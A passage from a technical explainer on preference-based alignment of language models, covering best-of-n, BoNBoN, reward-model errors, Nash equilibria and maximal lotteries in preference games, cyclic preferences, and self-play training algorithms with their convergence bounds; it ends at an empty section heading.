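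Training only on the best responses improved the model only slightly. The IPO part on its own constrains only the ratio between two probabilities, so the model can satisfy it by making both responses less likely, as long as the worse one falls further. In practice, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Adding training on the best responses prevents this.

Best-of-n only approximately minimises the second part of the loss, although Gui and colleagues state that it minimises both. For n = 2, the best and worst responses are two independent draws from μ, so the result for ordinary IPO applies. Their target of 1 corresponds to τ = 0.5, and the policy that minimises the second part then wins 65.7% of comparisons, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. This difference hardly matters in practice.

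The BoNBoN experiments used Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on dialogue and summarisation, with up to eight responses per prompt. BoNBoN had a better trade-off between win rate and unwanted changes than DPO or IPO, whether those methods were trained on the original human-labelled datasets or on the same best and worst responses. At comparable win rates, DPO and IPO nearly doubled the average length of a response, and the estimated KL divergence did not reflect this change well. However, an existing reward model both labelled the training data and measured the win rates. The experiments therefore show that BoNBoN does well when judged by the reward model used in training, but not whether people would prefer its responses.

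### Reward sizes and imperfect reward models

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so it suits win rates. It does less well at maximizing expected reward for a given KL divergence, because the best policy then depends on the size of the rewards. In an example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), plain best-of-n falls well short of the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n reaches about 50. The paper's alternative picks one of the n samples at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely, and comes close to the best trade-off for any n if the selection is soft enough. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound on the KL divergence of such a method that shrinks to zero as the selection becomes softer.

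Another limitation is that n must be a whole number, so the win rate jumps from 67% to 75% to 80%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead sets the number of samples to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution, so the developer can choose any average from one upwards. The resulting policy is almost identical to the best policy for the same expected reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the bound of Beirami and colleagues to study the gap between best-of-n and the KL-penalised optimum as responses become very long.

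These comparisons are easier to interpret if the reward model is correct. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) study best-of-n when the reward model makes errors. Earlier theory by Huang and colleagues measured success by expected reward and found best-of-n suboptimal. Sriraman and Block instead measure success by win rate, and the reward model's error by how often it misorders two responses drawn from μ. By these measures, best-of-n is optimal in both the win rate it achieves and the number of samples it needs, provided that the developer tunes n.

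Tuning n matters because a larger n gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake. For example, suppose 1% of the responses from μ are terrible but the reward model scores them above everything else, and it ranks the rest perfectly. This reward model misorders only about 2% of random pairs. Best-of-4 wins 77% of comparisons against μ, and the win rate peaks at about 82% for n = 9 or 10. With n = 100, at least one terrible response appears 63% of the time, and the win rate falls to 37%. Sriraman and Block propose a regularised version of best-of-n whose guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

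### Other opponents

A policy that beats μ may still lose to another policy. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes IPO as a best response to a policy that stays fixed during training, with no performance guarantee against stronger competitors.

Suppose the starting model is the policy that mostly writes c, and the KL penalty is negligible. Because b wins against this policy more often than a does, training produces a model that always gives b. A model that always gives a would beat it 70% of the time, but the developer would see only a large improvement over the starting model.

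A stronger opponent, such as a leading model from another company, would make the test harder but would still be only one opponent. Sriraman and Block extend their results to win rates against other policies, but only for policies close enough to μ. Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy that does well against every opponent, and note that an online version of IPO, a form of self-play, approximates such a policy.

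## Policies that no other policy beats

Instead of training against one fixed opponent, Munos and colleagues assume the worst one. For any policy π, an adversary finds the policy π' that does best against it, and the developer wants the π whose win rate holds up best:

max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

This objective describes a game in which one player picks a policy π and the other picks π'. The first receives P(π ≻ π') and the second receives P(π' ≻ π), so their payoffs add up to one. If both players use a policy that solves the objective, neither can gain by switching, so the policy is a Nash equilibrium of the game.

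In the a/b/c example, the solution is to always answer a. That policy wins 70% of comparisons with b, 60% with c and 50% with itself, so its worst result is 50%. Always answering b does worst against a, winning 30%. No policy has a worst result above 50%, because the adversary can copy it.

### Why an unbeaten policy exists

The second player can copy the first player's policy, so the first player can guarantee a win rate of at most 50%. To show that some policy reaches this limit, let v be the value of the objective, the highest win rate the first player can guarantee. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that the value is the same if the second player has to choose first. Because preferences are antisymmetric, the two players' positions are identical, so a second player who chooses first can guarantee itself v, which leaves the first player with 1 − v. Therefore v = 1 − v, and v is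 one half. The policy that solves the objective wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy.

The theorem requires the win rate to be linear in each policy, which is true by definition, and every mixture of permitted policies to be permitted too. The dice in the earlier example show why the second condition matters. If a developer may choose only π₁, π₂ or π₃, each loses to one of the others 5/9 of the time, so no policy is unbeaten. If the developer may also pick one of the three at random for each request, an equal mixture has a win rate of (1/2 + 5/9 + 4/9)/3 = 1/2 against each of them. A neural network of fixed size can't represent every mixture of the policies it can represent, so the guarantee is an idealisation for real models.

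"Unbeaten" is also weaker than it may sound. An equilibrium policy wins exactly half the time against every response it can produce. Those responses' win rates against the policy average 50%, because the policy draws with itself, and none can exceed 50%, so they all equal 50%.

### The duality gap

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. Cai and colleagues define it as the best result any policy gets against π, minus the worst result π gets against any policy:

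gap(π) = max over π₁ of P(π₁ ≻ π) − min over π₂ of P(π ≻ π₂)

Without a KL penalty, this equals twice the strongest opponent's win rate minus one, by antisymmetry. Because the win rate is linear in the opponent's policy, at least one of the strongest opponents always gives the same response, so we only need to check three opponents in the a/b/c example.

| Policy | Strongest opponent | Its win rate | Duality gap |
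|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | a | 50% | 0 |
| IPO policy from the last section (62%, 32%, 6%) | a | 57% | 0.14 |
| Equal thirds | a | 60% | 0.20 |
| Always b | a | 70% | 0.40 |
| Always c | b | 80% | 0.60 |

Nobody can test a language model against every possible opposing policy. A developer can train an opponent to exploit the model, but the result gives only a lower bound on how much the best opponent could exploit it. A small measured gap may mean that the policy is close to equilibrium or that the trained opponent was weak.

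### A KL penalty for both players

A game can have many equilibria. If judges are evenly split between two responses, every mixture of the two is unbeaten. Munos and colleagues make the solution unique by charging both players for moving away from the reference policy, so that the first player receives

P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π' ‖ μ)

The second player's penalty appears as a gain for the first, which keeps the sum of the payoffs at one.

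To see why only one equilibrium is left, suppose there were two, π₁ and π₂. Each would get one half against the other. Against π₁, an equal mixture of the two has a win rate equal to the average of theirs, but its KL divergence from μ is strictly less than the average of theirs, because the KL divergence is strictly convex. The mixture would then get more than one half against π₁, which is impossible if π₁ is an equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness differently, using an inequality in which the win rates cancel and only KL divergences remain.

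The solution is a best response to itself, so it has the form derived for a fixed opponent, with π* in the opponent's place:

π*(y) = μ(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π*)/τ) / Z

For the a/b/c example with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, this gives a, b and c probabilities of about 70%, 16% and 13%. The best policy against the reference policy gave them 62%, 32% and 6%. The probability of b is lower here because much of its advantage came from beating c, which the new opponent produces much less often.

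The penalty weakens the guarantee. A policy that always answers *a* still beats this equilibrium in about 55% of comparisons. Its payoff is only 46% once the KL terms are included, so it isn't a better move in the penalised game, but users' comparisons of the two models' answers don't include those terms.

### Cycles among people with consistent rankings

In the a/b/c example one response beats all the others, and finding the equilibrium is trivial. The game is more interesting when majorities run in a circle. Munos and colleagues show that this can happen even if every person has a consistent ranking. Three people score three responses, and each prefers the response with the higher score:

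| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Person 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer y1 to y2, persons 2 and 3 prefer y2 to y3, and persons 1 and 2 prefer y3 to y1. A randomly chosen person prefers each response to the next with probability 2/3, where y1 follows y3. The numbers are the same as those on the dice, but each now comes from a person instead of a throw. The dice won only 5/9 of the time because the two policies drew their numbers separately, whereas here one person judges both responses.

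When three responses form a preference cycle, each loses to one of the others two times out of three. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3, or half, of its comparisons against any one of them, so the equilibrium is an equal mixture.

No scores can reproduce such a cycle, since y1 would need a higher score than y2, y2 than y3, and y3 than y1. Conversely, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no ties and no cycles, some set of scores agrees with every majority. Agreeing with every majority is a much weaker requirement than fitting the Bradley–Terry model. No Bradley–Terry scores fit the a/b/c table, but any scores that rank a above b above c agree with its majorities.

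They also show that only cycles of three need checking, because any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle. If the third response in the longer cycle beats the first, the first three form a cycle. If the first beats the third, removing the second leaves a cycle that is one response shorter. Repeating this comparison eventually gives a cycle of three.

A cycle doesn't always affect the equilibrium, as another of their examples shows. Response y1 is preferred to y2 51% of the time, y2 to y3 51% and y3 to y1 54%, but a fourth response is preferred to these three 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. The equilibrium is therefore to always give the fourth. If there are no ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when one response beats every other. Otherwise it mixes at least three, because in a mix of two, the response that beats the other would also beat the mix.

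### How often cycles occur

When Liu, Long and colleagues split a simulated population at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, majority preferences formed a cycle in about 6% of cases. They also model labellers who each build a ranking by drawing a first choice with probability proportional to the responses' weights, then a second choice from those left, and so on. For a fixed number of labellers, at least three, the probability that some responses form a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The researchers conclude that a reward model cannot fully capture human preferences.

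This conclusion depends on whose preferences count. The model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a random labeller ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. An unlimited population of such labellers would therefore have no cycles. The cycles arise because a small panel's majorities differ by chance from those of the population it came from. If only the panel matters, the cycles are real, but a developer who uses three annotators to learn what millions of users prefer should treat them as sampling error.

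Language models used as judges sometimes have cyclic preferences. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took three models' answers to each AlpacaEval instruction and had a judge compare all three pairs. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4.0% and 8.5% of instructions produced a cycle, depending on the trio of models, and the rate was highest when the three were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the range was 21% to 23%. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

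Position bias affected over 96% of the instructions GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, so its cycles are weak evidence of circular preferences. It affected far fewer of those GPT-4-Turbo judged, and GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its verdicts. Xu and colleagues attribute these cycles to the model changing its criteria between comparisons when the answers are close in quality.

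When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions and showed the judge each pair in both orders, they found no cycle among the win rates of 20 models. The win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo drew with GPT-4o, so it would be expected to beat Claude 3 Opus as often as GPT-4o did, 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time. Small inconsistencies like this changed the leaderboard depending on which model served as the fixed opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever of the 20 was used.

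Other measurements are in the same low range. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a cycle rate of 2.0% for GPT-4o's labels on the Nectar dataset. Judge models that reasoned step by step before choosing between two responses were more accurate but produced more cycles, and Xu and colleagues also found more cycles with step-by-step reasoning. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) had ten language models choose between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 or an 11/24 chance of $4.00, and found 11 failures of transitivity in 600 statistical tests.

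A single model's repeated choices can also form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles as a mixture of several orderings, each of them consistent. Conflicting criteria also produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated benchmark measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as votes on which of two models was better, and found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects of a standard knowledge test. That figure is high partly because the search covered many trios of models and measures, and because speed and accuracy conflict.

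Some published cycles were deliberately selected. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built test sets of 216 to 363 cycles by switching between UltraFeedback's rating criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, from one pair to the next. These sets test whether a preference model can represent cycles, but they don't show how common cycles are. None of these studies measures how often people's preferences form cycles when they compare chatbots' answers. Liu, Long and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard for cycles in real-world data, but that study was about voters.

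In training, if a judge's position bias creates a cycle, the equilibrium will randomise among the responses even when people would agree on the best one.

### Three types of people

Munos and colleagues use another example to argue that the equilibrium suits a divided population better than the highest reward does. There are three responses and three types of people. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent:

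- type 1 always prefers y2 to y1
- type 2 always prefers y1 to y3
- type 3 always prefers y3 to y2

If each type makes up a third of the population, y2 beats y1 with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. By the same calculation, y1 beats y3 and y3 beats y2 with probability 2/3, so the majority preferences form a cycle and the equilibrium is an equal mixture of the three.

Now shrink type 1 to 1/3 − ε and let the other two grow to 1/3 + ε/2 each. The win probabilities become 2/3 − ε/2 for y2 over y1, and 2/3 + ε/4 for each of the other two. In a cycle of three, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The equilibrium is therefore

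(1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε)

which moves smoothly with ε. The reward behaves differently. With evenly sampled pairs, fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their average win rates, which are 1/2 + ε/4 for y1, 1/2 − ε/4 for y2 and 1/2 for y3. The highest-reward policy always gives y1 if ε is slightly positive and always gives y2 if it is slightly negative.

| ε | Types 1, 2, 3 | Equilibrium (y1, y2, y3) | Highest reward | Reward with KL penalty, β = 0.1 |
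|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 36%, 32%, 32% | 32%, 32%, 36% | y2 | 24%, 44%, 32% |
| 0 | 33% each | 33% each | three-way tie | 33% each |
| 0.03 | 30%, 35%, 35% | 35%, 35%, 30% | y1 | 44%, 24%, 32% |

The last column, which assumes a uniform reference policy, shows that the jump depends on leaving out the KL penalty. The fitted scores are only about ε apart, so with an ordinary penalty the policy still uses all three responses. A fair comparison would apply the penalty to both methods or to neither.

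The smoothness comes from the cycle and isn't a general property of equilibria. With two responses and a population split 51 to 49, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives the majority's answer, and it switches as soon as the majority does. Giving each type its preferred answer in proportion to the type's size is a separate aim, and the equilibrium in the table doesn't do this. When type 3 grows from 33% to 35%, the probability of y3 falls to 30%, even though type 3 prefers y3 to y2.

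### Maximal lotteries and von Neumann winners

Voting theorists had the same solution, the maximal lottery, decades before language models. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over candidates whose expected majority margin against every other distribution is at least zero, so it is equivalent to a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. It comes from the work of Kreweras and Fishburn on the margins described earlier. Dudík and colleagues called it a von Neumann winner in 2015, and Swamy and colleagues call it a minimax winner.

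*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalence for language models, counting ties as half a win. The proof still works when annotators must pick one response, if indifferent annotators pick at random. Given a complete table of preferences, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the lottery efficiently. The table for a language model would be astronomically large, so developers need the training algorithms in the next section.

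The voting literature also describes properties that are useful in training. If a policy is unbeaten in each of two populations, it is unbeaten in the combined one, because its win rate there is a weighted average of two numbers that are both at least one half. Swamy and colleagues point out that this helps developers who reuse preference datasets. An unbeaten lottery also stays unbeaten if a response to which it gives no probability is deleted, since the deletion only removes one of the adversary's options.

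### An experiment with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these properties on three copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained one copy with ordinary RLHF, used a second as its reward model, and trained the third by self-play on the same data. The prompt was to choose a favourite colour from red, blue and green, and the data were 2,048 comparisons by simulated people.

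In the first population, 40% of people ranked red first, green second and blue last, and the other 60% ranked blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats both red and green 60% of the time, so it wins 60% of its comparisons overall. Red wins 70% overall because everyone prefers it to green. The RLHF model almost always answered red, and the self-play model almost always answered blue.

When the simulation dropped green, RLHF switched to blue and the self-play model kept choosing blue. Everyone ranks green directly below red, so green acts like a slightly worse copy of red and gives it easy wins. A language model can write many slightly worse versions of any answer, so the mix of responses in the comparison data could also favour an answer by giving it easy wins.

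The third population's preferences formed a cycle like that of Munos and colleagues. The self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, and the RLHF model converged to green.

The experiment confirms that each method follows its own rule, but it doesn't show which answer is better in the first population. Blue is the last choice of 40% of people and red is nobody's last choice, so red could have the higher average welfare if those 40% strongly dislike blue. The experiment also avoids the main practical difficulty, estimating preferences over long texts, because it uses only three one-word answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues ask whether choices between pairs of sentences reveal what people prefer, and note that a suitable answer depends on context and that values change over time.

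### Random answers and narrow majorities

A mixed equilibrium chooses between answers at random, which users may not want. Language models already sample their answers, though, and where judges agree that a correct answer beats the incorrect ones, the equilibrium doesn't give the incorrect ones. It randomizes between substantively different answers only when the judges' preferences contain ties or cycles. Still, two people who ask the same question about a moral dilemma could receive opposite advice, and neither would know that the other answer was just as likely.

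Swamy and colleagues defend randomising by arguing that it never leaves a large part of the population consistently unhappy. In the three-person cycle, a model that always answers y1 gives one person her first choice, another her second and the third her last. The equal mixture gives each person her first, second and last choice a third of the time each. The average rank is the same, so the benefit is fairness over repeated use. On any single occasion, two of the three people would still have preferred some other particular answer.

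The opposite objection is that the equilibrium often doesn't randomise. In the four-response example of Liu, Long and colleagues, the equilibrium always gives the response that wins 51–53% of comparisons with each alternative, even though 47–49% of people prefer that alternative. They prove that such winners become rare as the number of responses grows, but the proof assumes the same small panels of labellers as their theorem on cycles. In a large population that follows their model, the response with the greatest weight beats every other, and the unpenalised equilibrium gives only that response.

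## Training by self-play: update rules and measured results

A language model has too many possible responses for linear programming to find the equilibrium, so developers approach it gradually by training the model against an opponent that changes as the model improves. The opponent is usually the model itself or something close to it, so researchers call this self-play. The methods differ mainly in which version of the model serves as the opponent and in how much the model changes in each round.

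### One step of Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD for the game with a KL penalty. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods that limit how far a policy can move in one step by charging it for its KL divergence from the old one. A round of Nash-MD begins by mixing the current policy π with the reference policy μ:

π^μ(y) = π(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) / Z

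Here η is the step size, τ is the strength of the KL penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a geometric mixture, an average of the logarithms of the probabilities. The algorithm then estimates how often each response beats responses drawn from the mixture, and reweights:

new π(y) = π^μ(y) · e^(η · P(y ≻ π^μ)) / Z'

This example uses the three-response cycle from the last section, in which judges prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3 and y3 to y1, each with probability 2/3. The reference policy is uniform, η is 1 and τ is 0.1, so the reference policy has a weight of 10% in the mixture.

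| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Mixture | 48.3% | 30.5% | 21.2% |
| Win rate against the mixture | 51.6% | 45.5% | 53.0% |
| Multiplier | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| New policy | 49.0% | 29.1% | 21.8% |

At the equilibrium, each response has probability one third. The update makes the most common response, y1, slightly less common and makes y3, which beats y1, more common. The probability of y2 falls even though it was already below one third, because y2 loses to y1 and the policy still produces y1 half the time. Overall, the policy moves closer to the equilibrium, as the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the policy falls from 0.070 to 0.057.

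With a language model, nobody can compute these sums over all responses. Munos and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. The model writes a response y, the opponent writes y', and the reward for y is

P(y ≻ y' | x) − 1/2 − τ · log( π(y | x) / μ(y | x) )

Subtracting 1/2 leaves the average update unchanged but reduces its noise. Sampling from the exact geometric mixture of the two models would require a sum over all texts. Mixing their probabilities one token at a time is easy but gives a slightly different distribution.

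### How much the convergence bound guarantees

Write K for the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the current policy. Munos and colleagues prove that one round of Nash-MD gives

new K ≤ (1 − ητ) · K + 2η²

Each round removes at least a fraction ητ of the distance and may add an error of up to 2η². With a fixed step size, this only guarantees that K eventually falls to about 2η/τ. With a step size that shrinks as η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) in round t, the distance after T rounds is at most

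8 / (τ² · (T + 1))

The bound applies to the policy from the last round, so the developer can release that model and delete the earlier ones.

The theorem can require many rounds to give a useful guarantee. The equilibrium earns at least 1/2 against μ after penalties, and its win rate cannot exceed 1, so its KL divergence from μ is at most 1/(2τ). Training starts from μ, so an untrained policy already meets this bound, and the theorem improves on it only after about 16/τ rounds. Reducing K to 0.01, which is enough to bring every win rate within about seven percentage points of the equilibrium's, takes up to 800/τ² rounds.

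| τ | Rounds before the bound beats not training | Rounds to guarantee K ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 160 | 80,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 8 million |
| 0.0025 | 6,400 | 128 million |

Researchers have used the penalty in the last row with real language models, in experiments of three rounds. Each round in the theorem also solves the update exactly, while a neural network only approximates the solution. The theorem shows that the procedure moves toward the right solution, but it doesn't explain why a short training run works.

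### Why plain self-play can circle the equilibrium

Without the reference policy, self-play multiplies each response's probability by e^(η · P(y ≻ π)). In the cycle above, with η = 1, this changes the policy from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to about (0.508, 0.285, 0.207). The distance from the equilibrium rises slightly, from 0.0702 to 0.0708.

At each step, the distance changes by the logarithm of the average multiplier, minus η times the equilibrium's win rate against the current policy. In this cycle that win rate is always one half. The current policy also wins half the time against itself, so the average multiplier is at least e^(η/2), because the exponential function curves upwards. The distance therefore never falls. The policy favours y1 until y3 becomes profitable, then y3 until y2 does, and then returns to y1. Near the equilibrium, one lap takes about 65 steps at this step size, and each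 lap is a little wider than the last.

The average of all the policies still converges. A learning algorithm has small regret if no single response would have done much better against the whole sequence of opponents. In self-play, those opponents are the model's own past policies, against which it won exactly half the time on average. If the regret after T rounds is R, no response beats the past policies more than 1/2 + R/T of the time on average. The win rate is linear in the opponent's policy, so the same bound holds against the average policy. For the multiplicative update with three responses and a well-chosen step size, a standard bound on R limits this win rate to 52.3% after 1,000 rounds.

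Using the average is awkward, however, because the developer would have to store every past model and pick one at random for each request, or train a new model to imitate the mixture. Researchers therefore prefer last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. Nash-MD achieves this because the pull towards μ is stronger than the outward drift.

Larger updates can make the circling much worse. If the model jumps to its best response to itself in every round, with τ = 0.05 and the same starting point, it gives y3 52% of the time after one round and 57% after two, then y2 87% of the time after three. In this cycle, full jumps converge only when τ is above about 0.096. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards General Preference Alignment* that they added a second KL penalty, on moving away from the previous policy, because of this instability.

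### One player is enough

A traditional way to find an equilibrium is to train two players against each other, but this requires keeping two models in memory and is known to be unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that in a preference game, a single player trained against itself can find the equilibrium.

The proof starts with two copies of the same learning algorithm at the same starting policy. Preferences are antisymmetric, so both copies face the same loss function and make the same update. They are therefore still identical in the next round, where the argument applies again. Since the copies never differ, the developer can train one copy against itself. The average policy is then within 2R/T of an equilibrium, on the scale where a win counts 1 and a loss −1.

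In the resulting algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), the model writes several responses to each prompt, and a preference model compares every pair. The reward for each response is the share of the other responses that it beats. Because those responses are sampled from the current policy, this share is an unbiased estimate of P(y ≻ π).

In the earlier example with responses a, b and c, judges prefer a to b 70% of the time, a to c 60% and b to c 80%. If the model writes one of each, the rewards are 0.65 for a, 0.55 for b and 0.30 for c. Suppose training makes a more common, and the next group contains a, a and b. Each a then gets a reward of 0.60, and the reward for b falls to 0.30 because its competitors changed.

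Every comparison has exactly one winner, so the rewards in a group always average one half, and the algorithm needs no separate estimate of how well the model usually does. But the reward doesn't measure whether a group is good or bad overall. The least bad of eight wrong answers gets the same reward as the best of eight excellent ones, if each beats all its siblings. Comparing every pair of eight siblings also takes 28 runs of the preference model.

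Self-play doesn't require a preference model. As explained earlier, a reward model fitted to a policy's own responses ideally reproduces their win rates against that policy. In that case, refitting the reward model every round and converting its scores to win rates would give the same rewards as a preference model.

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated robot-control tasks, not language models. When the preferences came from a single reward, SPO needed fewer samples than methods that repeatedly refit a reward model, and it learned about as fast when the researchers reversed some of the labels. With cyclic preferences, built by combining sub-populations, SPO consistently reached the mixed solution, while the reward-based method always converged to a single behaviour.

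### Self-play with labelled pairs

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so several methods turn self-play into a regression on labelled pairs, the simplest being online IPO. Ordinary IPO trains a model to beat whichever policy wrote the pairs. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) applies the same loss to pairs that the model being trained has just written, so the opponent is always the current model. If training reaches a point where the loss no longer changes the model, the model is its own best response, and so the equilibrium of the penalised game. Munos and colleagues classify the method as a neural-network version of mirror descent.

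Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) works in rounds. At the start of a round, the developer freezes the current model π_t, samples pairs from it, and has a judge label them. The next model then learns to satisfy, for each pair,

log( π(y) / π(y') ) = log( π_t^μ(y) / π_t^μ(y') ) + η · ( P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t) )

where π_t^μ is the same geometric mixture that Nash-MD uses. Nash-MD also measures win rates against this mixture, whereas INPO measures them against π_t. In the cycle above the two updates give the same result to two decimal places.

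A squared loss can fit the equation without measured win rates. As with IPO, the developer can set the same target for every labelled winner, and averaging over many pairs drawn from π_t gives the right difference in win rates. The step sizes used in practice are large. With η = 133, a typical value, a response that wins ten percentage points more often than another should gain 13.3 in log-odds relative to it, which multiplies the odds by more than 500,000. Spread over a response of several hundred tokens, this changes each token's probability only slightly.

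Hu and colleagues adapted INPO to image generators as Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization. They replaced the squared loss with a logistic one because the exact target would require each image's win rate against samples from the previous model. The logistic loss only pushes the model to rank the preferred image higher. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on a public dataset of people's choices between images, and report consistent improvements over other preference-based methods.

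### Looking ahead before each step

Plain self-play circles because each update responds to an opponent that is about to change. One remedy from game theory is to take a trial step, measure win rates against the resulting policy, and then use those win rates to take the real step from the original policy. In the cycle, with η = 1 and no KL penalty, this reduces the distance from 0.0702 to 0.0697, whereas the plain step increased it. Extragradient methods, including the mirror prox algorithm that Nemirovski published in 2004, work this way and measure win rates twice per step. Optimistic methods measure them only once per step because they reuse the previous measurement for the trial step.

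*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares several algorithms by how many steps they need to reach a duality gap of δ. A gap of 0.02 means the strongest opponent wins 51% of the time. The table below uses the paper's rates without logarithmic factors or constants.

| Method | Opponent | What converges | Steps | Cost of a round |
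|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent | Current policy | Average | 1/δ² | One gradient step |
| SPPO | Current policy | Average | 1/δ² | Many gradient steps |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) | Current policy | Final policy | 1/δ² | Many gradient steps |
| ONPO | Prediction from earlier rounds | Average | 1/δ | Many gradient steps |
| Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO) | Policy after a trial step | Final policy | 1/δ | One gradient step per update |
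| Optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) | Policy after a trial step | Final policy | log(1/δ), after an initial phase | One gradient step per update |

SPPO regresses the model's log-probabilities on estimated win rates, and is a different method from SPO despite sharing its full name. MPO builds on magnetic mirror descent, which pulls every update towards a reference policy. Cai and colleagues also list INPO among the methods whose final policy converges.

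At δ = 0.02, 1/δ² is 2,500 and 1/δ is 50, but the omitted constants can be much larger than either. The amount of computation per round matters as much. SPPO, MPO and ONPO set up a new loss in every round and train the model until it nearly minimises that loss, whereas EGPO and OMWU take a single gradient step per update.

The methods also differ in which game they solve. A KL penalty moves the equilibrium, as the a/b/c example showed, so a method that solves the penalised game with a fixed τ keeps a nonzero duality gap in the original game. Chen and colleagues instead prove that OMWU's final policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, and that after an initial phase its distance from equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step (linear convergence). Earlier work had proved this only for games with a unique equilibrium, and its bounds grew exponentially with the game's constants,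 whereas the new bounds grow polynomially.

Their theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. Every response then wins exactly half its comparisons against that equilibrium. A cycle satisfies the assumption, but the a/b/c example doesn't, because its only equilibrium gives b and c zero probability. For a language model, the assumption would mean that even gibberish wins half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. The bound on the length of the initial phase contains the factor 1/ε⁶, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. With a thousand equally likely responses, that factor would be 10¹⁸, though Chen and colleagues say that neither of their bounds is tight.

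Chen and colleagues tested the methods on randomly generated preference tables with 10 responses, and with 100 responses when a neural network represented the policy. On the smaller tables, OMWU's duality gap shrank at a linear rate every time, while the methods with a KL penalty stalled at a gap set by the penalty. SPPO, MPO and ONPO failed to converge, even after an extensive search for good settings, and ran 3 to 10 times longer than the others. These three methods took ten gradient steps per round, which may have been too few. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to fine-tune a language model, so they did not test whether OMWU's advantage holds for language models.

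### Responses the model never writes

The convergence results assume that the algorithm knows every win rate. But in training, the developer learns about a response only if it is sampled and a judge compares it with another. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that INPO can miss a good response almost indefinitely.

With a KL penalty of weight τ, a response's odds against another can rise at the equilibrium by a factor of e^(Δ/τ), where Δ is the difference in their win rates. At τ = 0.01, a response that starts with a probability of e^(−25), about one in 70 billion, can become the most likely answer if its win rate is more than 25 points higher. But a model that learns only from its own samples would almost never produce that response for a judge to see. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which INPO could draw 900 million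 samples at τ = 0.01 and still have a 95% chance of remaining a constant distance from the equilibrium.

This is a worst case. INPO improves real models with τ = 0.0025, a value at which the same formula would require an impractically large number of samples. A language model's responses share parameters, so learning that concise answers win can raise the probability of an answer the model has never written. The construction has no shared parameters, but it identifies a gap in the theory, since earlier analyses assumed the preferences were known.

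Nan and colleagues propose Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), which adds a second policy to look for informative responses. This explorer favours responses on which the current model and some alternative model still disagree strongly and about which the collected pairs provide little information. The main model gets an extra reward for keeping its own recent samples likely, which keeps each update small. They prove that the number of samples ENPO needs doesn't grow exponentially in 1/τ. The theoretical version still needs far too many judgments to run, about a million in round 100 alone. Their experiments use a simplified version, DENPO, which replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes little compute.

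### The first experiment: summaries of Reddit posts

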